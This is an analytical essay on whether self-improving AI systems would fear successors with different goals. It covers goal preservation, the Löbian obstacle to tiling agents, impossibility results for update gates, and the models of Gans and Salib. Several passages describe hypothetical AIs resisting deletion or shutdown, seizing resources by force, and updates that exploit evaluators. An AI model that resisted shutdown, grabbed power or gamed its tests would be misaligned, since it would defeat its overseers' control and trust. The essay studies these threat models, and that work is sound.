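Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function if storing that part took more resources than it was ever likely to be worth. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate.

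Other exceptions depend on the presence of other agents. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds to its goals a desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and reveals this to others as a deterrent. Bostrom suggests that an agent could adopt keeping its past commitments as a final goal and let potential partners verify this. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020) suggests that AIs in highly competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function, one designed to influence other agents favourably.

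This suggests a way the obsolescence argument could work. Suppose that several AIs of similar strength expect one of them to pull ahead, but none knows which. Each could make sparing those left behind one of its final goals, on condition that the others did the same. The winner would keep sparing them even after it had nothing to fear, because it would want to preserve that goal. It therefore wouldn't need a selfish reason to follow Good's Meta-Golden Rule, which otherwise breaks down when the last agent has no such reason.

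The AIs would need to be able to inspect one another's goals, since each would benefit from pretending to have changed. They would also have to reach the agreement while they were still roughly equal. An AI that never had rivals would have no reason to join, so the agreement doesn't help in the case of a singleton.

### Faster hardware and more copies

Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI considering an upgrade faces much the same danger as humans considering whether to build a powerful AI. The more capable system may have different goals, and it will be better at pursuing them. Salib finds some risk in every form of self-improvement he considers, though much less in some than in others.

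Faster hardware looks like the safest way for an AI to improve itself, because moving the same program to better chips doesn't rewrite its goals. Salib agrees that this is relatively limited and low-risk. One difficulty he raises is that the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which would give humans a better chance of noticing and stopping it.

He also suggests that speed alone could produce new priorities. A computer emulation of a human brain, running very fast, would find the outside world painfully slow and would approach problems differently from the person it copied. This is a good reason to expect different behaviour but a weaker reason to expect different final goals, because a fixed program that gives the same answers sooner still has the same goals. The risk is greater if the AI learns from experience as it runs. At a thousand times the speed, any drift in its goals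 that would have taken a thousand years would take one year.

An AI could also run many copies of itself at once. An exact copy has the same goals as the original at first, but Salib points out that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often behave in ways that don't match their members' goals. He is more worried about goals that refer to the agent that has them. If an AI wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself, a copy of it will want to maximise the metal that the copy bends, and the two will compete for metal. If a million such copies divided the supply equally, the original would get a millionth of it.

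Salib thinks goals like this are likely to be the default, because training usually has to reward an AI for its own actions. An AI rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little about making them.

Whether a copy would compete with the original AI depends on how the goal is worded. Salib's example is "maximize the metal that AI1 bends", where AI1 is the original. A copy that took the name literally would work for AI1 and make an ideal assistant. It would become a competitor only if the goal referred to the copy itself, like the "me" in "keep me running". Training might produce either kind of goal, and the AI might not know which it had until it met its copy. The original could limit the danger by deleting each copy once its task was done, but a copy that wanted to bend metal itself would have a reason to resist.

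Copies don't fit the obsolescence argument very well. Each copy is only as strong as the original, so the ordinary golden rule may be enough. Only the whole group could overpower the original.

### Further training and new code

Further training has produced much larger gains in capability than an AI could get from copying itself, and it carries the clearest risk to the AI's goals. An AI could continue its own training on new data, which would adjust its weights. Training rewards a system according to an objective function, a formula that scores what the system does. Even if the AI used the same objective function again, its goals might change.

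Salib answers that the AI may not care about the objective function. Training rewards anything that leads to a high score, so a system can learn to value something that merely went along with the score, which is called goal misgeneralisation. For example, an AI that received rewards for making paperclips might have learned to value bending metal. With further training on the same objective, it might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The new version would score higher, but the upgrade would be a disaster for the old version, which valued bending.

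He cites a 2022 experiment in which an AI in a virtual environment used keys to open chests. The training environments always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value the keys at least as much as opening the chests.

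Salib gives several reasons to expect this more generally. Many goals fit the training rewards equally well, and once a system starts pursuing one, continuing may be easier than starting again. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. People plan their mornings around food, and would struggle to plan them around how many descendants they will have.

The experiment shows that training can give an AI an unintended goal. It doesn't test whether an AI with settled goals could preserve them by choosing its own training data. Such an AI might do better than its human designers did. But Salib's main point still applies, because the AI can easily copy only the objective function. Its real goals are spread across billions of weights, and it would have to understand them before it could check that they had survived.

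It would help if the AI changed itself in small steps and ran tests after each one. If a test failed, the AI could restore a backup, but if the version running the test had already shifted its goals, it would have no reason to do so. The AI could instead leave a copy of the old version in charge of the tests, but that would be binding a successor.

Salib treats rewriting code and retraining together, since an AI that continues its training is altering its own code in a broad sense. The two are worth separating for modern systems, because an AI could improve itself without changing its weights. It could speed up the program that runs them, which is small by comparison, or give itself a better memory or better tools. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent might make harmless changes of this sort. Replacing the weights with a new design would be much more dangerous, because the AI would have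 to transfer its goals to that design.

The AI might think this worth the risk if the new design stored its goals explicitly, as Omohundro expects advanced systems to do. Once it had written its goals down in a form it could read, it could copy them exactly through all later upgrades. Any mistake made in writing them down would be copied too, so most of the risk would come from the upgrade in which it first wrote them down.

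Writing down an AI's goals may also be difficult. Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* that even an AI with the goal "maximize paperclips" would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long counts when it is too small to hold paper. If its goals had never settled these questions, it would have no existing answer to preserve.

### A hundred upgrades

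Small risks add up over many upgrades. If each upgrade preserves the AI's goals with probability q, and the risks are independent, the goals survive n upgrades with probability qⁿ.

| Chance that one upgrade preserves the goals | After 10 upgrades | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An AI that is 99 percent sure that each upgrade will preserve its goals will probably have lost them by the hundredth upgrade, but at 99.99 percent it will almost certainly still have them.

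We can apply the condition to these figures by treating a version with changed goals as another agent outside the AI's control, so that p is the chance that the goals have changed. Suppose again that L is 0.8 and that keeping the protective norm means giving up a thousandth of what the AI values. If each upgrade has a 0.99 chance of preserving the AI's goals, p is about 0.63 after 100 upgrades, and the norm is worth keeping if d is above about 0.002. If that chance is 0.9999, p is about 0.01 and d has to be above about 0.126, which means a good record would have to raise the AI's chance of mercy by almost 13 percentage points.

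It's hard to see what mercy would mean for an AI that upgrades itself in place. When another machine supersedes an AI, the old AI may still be running, and the new one can spare it. After an upgrade in place, the old version no longer exists, so the changed machine could show mercy only by running a stored backup or leaving some resources for its former goals. It would remember having protected weaker agents, and it might protect the backup too if that habit had survived the upgrade. But an upgrade that changed its other goals could easily have changed the habit as well. This makes d hard to estimate and gives the AI another reason to work directly on preserving its goals.

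The assumption that every upgrade is equally risky is also doubtful. A more intelligent AI might be better at checking the next change. If the first upgrade had a 1 percent chance of altering its goals and each later one had half the risk of the one before, the goals would have about a 98 percent chance of surviving any number of upgrades. But more capable versions might also be more complicated and harder to check, which would raise the risk.

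A rational AI might knowingly accept a series of upgrades that would probably change its goals. Suppose each upgrade has a 99 percent chance of preserving its goals, and lets it achieve 2 percent more of them if they survive and nothing if they don't. After a hundred upgrades, it would have a 37 percent chance of achieving more than seven times as much as it could have without them. Counting the chance that it achieves nothing, the average is about 2.7 times as much. An AI that cared only about the average would go ahead.

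### Is the upgraded machine the same agent?

The claim that an AI can't be superseded by itself seems to depend on what counts as itself. In Salib's view, an AI has to ask whether its goals will survive, whether or not the later machine is literally the same individual. If the new version would have the wrong goals, he thinks the AI should neither create it nor become it.

For a paperclip maximizer, which doesn't care who makes the paperclips, this seems right. But Salib's objection to copies depends on goals that refer to the agent itself, and identity matters to an AI with such goals. An AI that wants to bend metal itself has to know whether metal bent by the upgraded machine will count as metal it bent. If so, upgrading in place is much better than building a separate successor, because the AI won't have a successor to compete with. If not, the upgrade would in effect replace the AI with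 a different one, even if the wording of its goal stays exactly the same.

Petersen doubts that there is a fact about whether a later AI is the same AI as an earlier one. He argues that when software can split and duplicate itself, there is no sharp line between a future self that fulfils an AI's goals and a separate descendant that does so. He uses "successor" for both.

Petersen illustrates the importance of goals with Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street developed from an example by Derek Parfit. Hortense cares about pain as most people do, except that she is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. She therefore books an operation for a Tuesday and saves money by going without some of the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel. She might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every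 detail of the plan. Petersen thinks that someone who expects a future self to have fundamentally different final goals is arguably expecting a different person.

An AI that expects an upgrade to change its goals is in a worse position than Hortense, because its later self will also be more intelligent. Any constraints it sets up beforehand play the same role as her hired thugs. If Petersen is right, the claim that the stronger agent is always the AI itself is true only when its goals survive the upgrade, so the claim can't show that the AI is safe from a change in its goals.

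Petersen uses the same blurred boundaries to reach a more hopeful conclusion. An AI with a complicated goal would have to work out what the goal was, and he thinks it would look for guidance to its predecessors, including the humans who designed it. Those designers would have wanted useful paperclips and a world with people in it to use them. Since their goals are connected to other people's, the AI might give weight to everyone's. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, and accepts that the argument doesn't work for an AI with a simple goal that it doesn't need to learn.

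If he is right, the AI would protect humans because their wishes helped it decide what it wanted, not because it feared a stronger agent. But his argument needs more than blurred boundaries. Goal preservation gives an AI a reason to pass on its own goals, but not obviously a reason to adopt the goals of those who came before it. An AI could understand exactly why its designers wanted paperclips without sharing that goal.

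### When improvement in place is a real escape

An AI that improves itself in place avoids being superseded if the upgrade doesn't change whatever determines its goals. Faster chips, better tools and more efficient software for running the same weights mostly meet this condition. The AI then doesn't have to align a successor, because it never creates new goals that might be wrong. An AI with goals about itself may also benefit from upgrading in place, if it regards the later machine as itself.

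An AI that retrains or redesigns itself still has to solve the problem of aligning a successor, whether or not the new system runs on the same computer. Upgrading in place may be more dangerous than building a separate successor, because no predecessor remains to notice a mistake. If the AI can solve the alignment problem, it may not need to upgrade in place. Salib notes that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that was perfectly aligned with its highest priorities.

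Much therefore depends on how far an AI could get with the safer upgrades alone. An AI with no rivals could safely stop there. Bostrom observes that intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses, and gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An AI that competes with others has less choice. If it limits itself to faster chips and better tools, a rival that takes the risk of retraining may overtake it. The rival may have lost its original goals in the process, but it will still be able to dispossess the more cautious AI.

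## An AI that must prove its successor safe: the tiling problem

An AI could refuse to redesign itself or build a more capable system until it has a mathematical proof that the new system will serve its goals. Such a proof would give it about as much control over its successor as it could have, so it would not need the successor's mercy. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine like this in 2003, called the Gödel machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the machine runs an ordinary program while another part searches for a proof that would justify a rewrite, and it switches to the new program only when it finds one.

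In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent of this kind could approve a successor much like itself, which could approve another, and so on indefinitely. They called this tiling, because the same design repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest design fails because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

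### What the builder has to prove

The builder reasons in a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. T is strong enough to describe its own proofs, as ordinary arithmetic is. The builder takes an action only if T proves that the action will achieve the builder's goal. Its successor will follow the same rule, but with faster hardware or a better way of searching for proofs.

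If the builder could list everything the successor would ever do, it could check each action itself. But then the successor would never do anything that the builder hadn't already worked out, and there would be little point in building it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", which requires any result about trust to allow for a builder that can't predict its successor's choices. The builder therefore has to approve the successor in general:

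1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. The builder wants to conclude that every action the successor takes will achieve the goal.
3. For each statement S of the form "this action achieves the goal", the builder therefore needs T to prove "if T proves S, then S is true".

The third step fails, even though the builder already relies on T for everything it does. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T already proves S. The builder can therefore trust the successor only about actions it has checked for itself.

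### Why Löb's theorem holds

Suppose that T does prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S. Arithmetic can encode sentences as numbers, so one can write a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then S is true". The rest follows in five steps:

1. Imagine that T proves L. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so T also proves that it proves L. According to L, S follows from exactly that, so T proves S.
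2. T can carry out this reasoning itself. It therefore proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
3. By the original supposition, T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Joining the two gives "if T proves L, then S is true".
4. That sentence is L, so T has now proved L.
5. T therefore also proves that it proves L, and by step 3 it proves S.

This holds whether or not S is true. If T could prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for every statement S, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and so T would prove that 0 = 1. T would then be inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that every possible successor is safe.

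The builder can get round the theorem by using a stronger theory than its successor. It can add to T the axiom that whatever T proves is true, and then approve a successor that reasons in plain T. That successor can approve only a successor that uses a still weaker theory. If the first builder's theory is 100 such steps above the weakest, there can be at most 100 approvals. The last machine may be far faster than the first, but it accepts fewer arguments and can't approve a successor by this method.

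An AI doesn't avoid this problem by modifying its own code instead of building a successor, however much it wants to keep its goals. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), an early response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, notes that a machine considering such a change can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound.

### Ways round the obstacle

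Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe parametric polymorphism, which lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. Under an extra axiom, if κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

Suppose the goal is to avoid a disaster, and each agent must prove, before it acts, that κ safe steps will follow. The builder can't conclude that its successor will bring κ safe steps, but the axiom lets it conclude that there will be κ − 1. Building the successor is itself one safe step, which brings the total to κ, as the builder had to prove. The successor can approve the next machine in the same way, and no generation is weaker than the one before.

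The axiom is also safe to believe. It makes no claim when κ is 0. If the theory is sound when κ is 5, everything it proves about κ is true of 5, so the axiom is true when κ is 6, and the same reasoning works for every larger number. Someone outside the theory can therefore see that the line of machines will be safe for any finite number of steps. The machines themselves can prove only that they will be safe for κ steps, and they can't prove that κ is above zero. If they could, the theory would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can do. The method also needs a goal that divides neatly into steps.

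*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The builder then only has to judge whether a particular conclusion justifies a particular action, which is an easier problem. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean barring it from changing some of its own code. Both versions limit the successor, because the builder becomes a bottleneck in the first and the protected code never improves in the second.

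*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2013) replaced proof with probability. An agent in this system can know its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not always exactly, and this slight imprecision is enough to prevent a paradox. For example, if the agent gives a statement a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it is certain that it does so.

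The trick is easier to see in a related device, the reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle flips a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong. The drawback is that the oracle gives no useful information at that exact boundary. Probabilistic reflection has a greater drawback, because Christiano and his co-authors proved only that suitable probabilities exist, and no computer could calculate them all.

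Trusting successors too much also causes problems. In 2013, Yudkowsky described a "procrastination paradox" in which an agent has to press a button but can do so at any time. At every moment it can leave the task to its later self, which reasons the same way, so it never presses the button. An AI that found its successors perfectly trustworthy might leave all its work to them.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a prediction market whose prices no efficient trading strategy can exploit without limit. In the long run, the algorithm learns to rely on its own future judgement. On the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 0.9, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 0.9 now. But this guarantee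 holds only in the limit and doesn't bound how many bad judgements come first. It also covers only beliefs, and a successor with accurate beliefs may still have the wrong goals.

One could also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to three rules that many logics of knowledge and belief share. Roughly, an agent believes whatever is provable, believes what follows from its beliefs, and believes that it has those beliefs. Once sentences can refer to themselves, these rules lead to Löb's theorem, and standard assumptions about knowledge or belief then produce a contradiction. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this, though any such logic has to weaken some principle that looked reasonable.

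### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Demski and his co-authors drop the demand for proof. Their agents maximise expected utility, and as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013, Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance.

The agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average. Under most decision theories, the agent would keep its $10 once it had seen heads, so before the flip it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless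 agent would already pay, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

An updateless AI might follow the protective norm for a similar reason. Even after learning that it was the strongest agent there would ever be, it might keep a rule it would have wanted to commit to while it could still have ended up among the weak. That would fill the gap in Good's Meta-Golden Rule, but only if the AI started out believing it had a real chance of ending up weak.

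Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses its whole plan at once, covering every situation it might meet. They assume that the agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it decides. Then for any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because no powerful agent could realistically settle everything in one calculation.

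An agent that decides one situation at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and wipes its memory in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, red is the better choice, though it would have done better by pressing green both times. Demski and his co-authors prove that this kind of agent won't prefer to modify itself either, but only by making what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it never fails to coordinate with itself in this way.

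They then replace it with narrower assumptions. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed draft on a personal website, the resulting theorem still assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The draft claims to remove this requirement by using logical induction, so that any apparent gain from self-modification shrinks to zero on average over time. One version requires the agent to explore its environment, which would be a dangerous way to learn about successors because a single bad one might prevent further exploration.

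This work is still far from practical use. *coherent care*, an essay on LessWrong, opens with its author still looking for the next tiling theorem. Demski is now asking when one logical inductor should trust another, according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS. One inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other represents progress in AI. MATS says the research would produce advice for engineers of language models if it went well.

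*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit on automated checks of AI updates. It considers a gate, a program that must accept or reject each proposed update in finite time. No gate that must handle every possible program can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Letting the gate flip coins and err up to a third of the time doesn't help, because an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of flips and give the more likely answer.

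An AI that fears its successor can settle for a test that never accepts a bad successor but sometimes rejects a good one. It would miss some improvements, which matters mainly if it has rivals.

A gate can do both jobs if it considers a fixed number of candidates, runs each for a fixed time and judges them only on their performance in that time. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates that each raise this limited score and lower the true one. An AI could approve a hundred successors in a row, each better than the last on all its tests, and end up with one that served its goals much worse than the first.

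### How much confidence is enough?

The obsolescence argument needs an AI that fears its successor, and Löb's theorem doesn't give an AI reason to fear one. An AI that acts only on proof won't build a successor it can't prove safe, so that successor can't supersede it. It may stop improving and fall behind its rivals, but then it has reason to fear those rivals rather than a successor. An AI willing to build a successor without proof is already weighing probabilities, and it can be very confident that T is sound. Few mathematicians doubt that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, although arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

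This doubt doesn't grow with the number of successors either. If every generation reasons in T and T is sound, all their proofs are correct. An AI that is 99.9999 percent sure that T is sound therefore has a one in a million doubt about all the proofs together.

Other doubts do add up, as they do over a series of upgrades in place. A proof about a successor assumes that its hardware works, that the description of the world is accurate and that the formal goal matches the real one. Suppose again that d is 0.01 and L is 0.8, as for the singleton. If successors fail independently and the AI has no other rivals, it can ignore the protective norm as long as the risk from each successor is below these levels:

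| Successors in the line | If the norm costs a thousandth | If the norm costs a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 750 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 7.5 million | 1 in 8 billion |

An AI that plans one successor and is 99 percent sure of it can therefore do without the norm if keeping it means giving up a thousandth of what the AI values. It would still have reason to keep the norm if it had to give up only a millionth. The argument that an AI can rely on control over its successors instead of the norm therefore works only if the AI is highly confident in that control. How confident it must be depends on how much it would give up by keeping the norm and how many successors will follow.

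Testing alone could show that the risk of failure is as low as the larger figures in the table, but hardly as low as the smaller ones. To be 95 percent sure that successors fail less than once in 800,000 times, an AI would need about 2.4 million independent trials without a failure. Proof doesn't require trials, which makes it attractive to an AI that expects to change itself very often. The proof could rest on a theory that the AI merely has good reason to believe. The AI could also plan fewer, larger upgrades, though each might then be harder to check.

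Assuming that failures are independent may overstate or understate the risk. If a method of building successors is sound, it may work every time, and most of the risk lies in adopting it, not in repeating it. But a flaw in the method could affect every successor, and if the tests shared that flaw, passing many of them would give the AI unjustified confidence.

### Systems that prove nothing about themselves

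Today's AI systems don't face the Löbian obstacle in this form. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2014 that the field's recent successes came from statistical learning rather than logic. A trained neural network doesn't reason in a fixed theory T or wait for a proof before it acts, so Löb's theorem doesn't limit which successors it would approve, and it could easily approve a bad one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, raises two difficulties that remain even if no proof is required. The successor may be more intelligent than its builder, and the builder may not fully understand its own goals. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) asks only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, but argues that self-improving systems lack something more basic, an accurate model of how they process information, make mistakes and respond to changes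 in themselves.

The result about gates carries over better, because a network and the test it must pass are both programs. Moser and his co-authors say that systems that propose updates now routinely exploit the evaluator instead of improving. Their impossibility proof concerns the worst case, and few real updates will contain a copy of their own test and do the opposite of its verdict. But training favours whatever passes the test, so a trained successor may be closer to the worst case than a program picked at random.

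Recent work inspired by the Gödel machine no longer relies on proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, studies coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems of this type mostly built on the versions with the best benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues found that a good score is a poor guide to an agent's potential for further self-improvement, and they propose judging an agent by its descendants instead. They measured programming skill, not goals. But an AI that chose its successor by test results would have a similar problem with goals, because it would know little about what that successor would go on to build.

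## AIs that fear their own successors: the models of Gans and Salib

The economist Joshua Gans and the law professor Peter Salib have each argued that an AI would not build a more capable successor if it could not make the successor share its goals. Such an AI could neither prove a successor safe nor test one well enough to trust it, and humans who develop AI are in much the same position. If it built one anyway, it would risk being superseded by a system with different goals.

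### The jungle economy

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018) uses a model in which agents get what they want by force, whereas in most economic models they trade. Gans adapted this "jungle" model from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein. In it, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. Taking uses up no resources, and the weak can't band together. Humans range in strength from 0 to 1. An AI that is stronger than 1 and can always use more resources ends up with everything.

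A newly activated AI, however, starts with a strength of 0 and has to spend resources to become stronger. It will keep doing so as long as overtaking the next person gains it more than it spends. Suppose humans own one unit of resources in total, spread evenly along the scale, so an AI of strength y can take y units. If reaching strength y requires 0.3y² units, the AI gains by overtaking everyone, which uses 0.3 units and leaves it 0.7 for paperclips. If reaching strength y requires y² units instead, the AI stops at y = 0.5, because going further would use more resources than it gained, and it robs only the weaker half of humanity.

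Each step can also use only the resources the AI has already taken, so the first step must require none. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine the AI starting by persuading people or trading services with them.

In Gans's jungle model, a stronger agent takes whatever it can use from a weaker one, regardless of how the weaker agent behaved in the past. The responsiveness d is therefore zero by assumption, and an agent can never gain by following the protective norm. An AI in this model can protect itself from a stronger successor only by not creating one. This is not a criticism of Gans, who wasn't testing the obsolescence argument.

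### Why the paperclip maker stops

Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in accumulating it. He defends this by appealing to the division of labour, which Charles Babbage applied to mental work in 1832. A specialist should do the job better and improve faster than an AI that also makes paperclips.

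An agent that is thinking of switching on another AI has a control problem, in Gans's definition, if three conditions hold:

1. The agent and the new AI have different interests.
2. The new AI wants more resources than the agent and everyone no stronger than the agent own between them.
3. The new AI is more powerful than the agent.

The second condition implies that a new AI that wants few resources could take them all from weaker agents and leave alone the agent that switched it on. Taken literally, this gives a powerful agent a reason to keep some weaker agents around, with plenty of resources for its successor to take first. The weaker agents would still be robbed, though, and the strategy wouldn't work against a successor that wanted unlimited resources.

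The three conditions describe humans who are about to switch on a paperclip maximizer. Gans points out that they also describe a paperclip maximizer about to switch on a power-accumulating AI:

1. The paperclip AI has no strength of its own, so it needs the specialist if it wants to take anything by force.
2. The specialist wants only power, and will spend everything it gets on becoming more powerful.
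3. It will soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and will take that AI's resources too.
4. The paperclip AI will then make no paperclips at all, whereas it would have made some if it had left the specialist off.

So the AI doesn't switch on the one that specialises in accumulating power. It will still switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they don't accumulate power and it can withhold resources from them. A research AI could in principle switch on a power-accumulating AI, but it would then lose its own resources, so it has the same reason not to.

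The paperclip AI might try to avoid this problem by giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it acquires, but Gans doubts that this would work. Once the specialist had done its job, it would have no further purpose, but it could never be quite certain that nobody would need it again or that it had enough power. Since switching itself off would be irreversible, it would stay on and keep accumulating power, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips.

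Gans concludes that AIs of this kind would remain powerless and have to get their resources by voluntary trade, so a paperclip AI could not make humans worse off.

### What the assumptions rule out

The assumption that an AI can improve only by employing other AIs rules out an AI that improves itself. If the paperclip AI could make itself stronger, it would have no second agent to fear and, as in the earlier version of the model, might overtake everyone. Gans acknowledges this. The danger to humans would return if an AI could change itself and still commit its later self to its original goals, but whether it could is, he writes, "not a question this paper can answer".

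An AI may not need to solve that problem. With enough computers and robots, it could become very powerful without changing its goals or building anything with its own goals.

It is also doubtful that research can be separated from power, since research into diseases, materials or computer security can produce weapons. A paperclip AI with a good enough research specialist under its control might be able to take what it wanted without switching on an AI that sought power.

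Salib thought Gans's assumptions were open to dispute, including the one that the AI couldn't solve the alignment problem. He tried to reach a similar conclusion without them.

### Six orders for three abilities

Salib starts with a story about a paperclip AI that builds a more powerful system and directs it to collect the world's steel. The new system begins taking apart the hardware that the paperclip AI runs on. The paperclip AI tries to disable it but fails.

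In his view, three abilities determine whether a real AI would avoid this mistake. They are the ability to improve itself, the ability to apprehend the risk of doing so, and the ability to align the improved version. An AI without the first has no decision to make. If it has the first but not the second, it will go ahead without hesitating, and if it has the third, it has nothing to fear. The abilities could appear in six orders:

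| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to humans, before Salib considers likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
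| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks that by far the most likely order is risk, then improvement, then alignment. He assumes that AI systems get better at most things together, so they will usually solve easier problems before harder ones, as a mathematics student usually proves Pythagoras's theorem before the Poincaré conjecture. He then ranks the three abilities by difficulty.

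Recognizing the risk should be easier for an AI than improving itself. To recognize the risk, it has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement requires the same understanding, but the AI must also know that it is an AI and be able to do machine-learning research beyond the state of the art.

Aligning AI should be harder than recognizing its dangers or making it more capable. Apparently, few of the capable AIs that could be built would share their maker's goals, so anyone looking for a way to build one that does will probably discover many ways to build the other kinds first. Among humans, most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib found a similar pattern in GPT-4, which could readily explain why a more capable AI would be a threat,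 even to another AI, but didn't yet seem very good at machine-learning research.

He also responds to the objection that alignment might come earlier. If alignment were easier than improving AI, which humans can already do, they would probably solve it very soon, and their AIs would be safe. So if AIs had no reason to fear their successors, humans would have little reason to fear AIs. This argument is clever but incomplete, because alignment might be easy for an AI that can read its own weights and still be hard for humans, and the AI would have no obligation to share its methods.

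His ranking has another weak point. He concedes in a footnote that humans might build narrow systems that improve AI without understanding their own goals. He calls this a serious danger but excludes it because such tools wouldn't be improving themselves in his sense. Yet a system that does machine-learning research on its developer's instructions might be such a tool. It might even be able to explain the risk when asked, but never connect it with its own work.

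The other weak point is that he treats alignment as a single problem that an AI has either solved or not. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that the first AIs to rival humans might begin by building a successor that is only slightly more capable and that they can still trust. An AI could get a long way in small steps without a general solution. It would have to align each successor very reliably, though, because small risks would add up, as they do over a series of upgrades in place.

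### A plateau near human level?

Salib predicts from his ranking that progress will plateau, "at least if AIs have their way", once AIs reach roughly human-level capabilities, meaning they can do any cognitive task as well as an average human. He reasons that an average person can understand the danger of a more capable AI, so an AI clever enough to improve itself could understand it too. It would then stop improving itself and work on alignment. Humans would have a fighting chance of solving alignment first, while the AIs were still no more capable than humans. In an interview with Lawfare, he said that the danger from repeated self-improvement would be "somewhat lower" than the standard story suggests if AIs could recognize the risk first.

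He first posted the paper in May 2023. There has been no plateau since, and progress on Epoch AI's index has sped up.

This doesn't refute Salib, because developers decide what to train and when to replace it, and the outgoing model can't stop them. It is also debatable whether any system has reached the level he had in mind, since a model can be far better than an average person at programming and worse at other things. But continued progress makes his prediction a much less useful guide to what will happen. Salib himself warned that humans could waste their opportunity by pushing AI beyond human level without any help from self-improving AI.

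Developers are also getting AI to do more of the research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes 23 proposals from the think tank IFP for dealing with the risks of "further automating AI R&D". The proposals are meant for policymakers, who would have to bring about any slowdown needed. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a preprint, examines evidence that automation is likely to accelerate capability research much more than alignment research. If that is right, Salib was right to put alignment last. But developers would press on during the period in which he expected their cautious AIs to wait.

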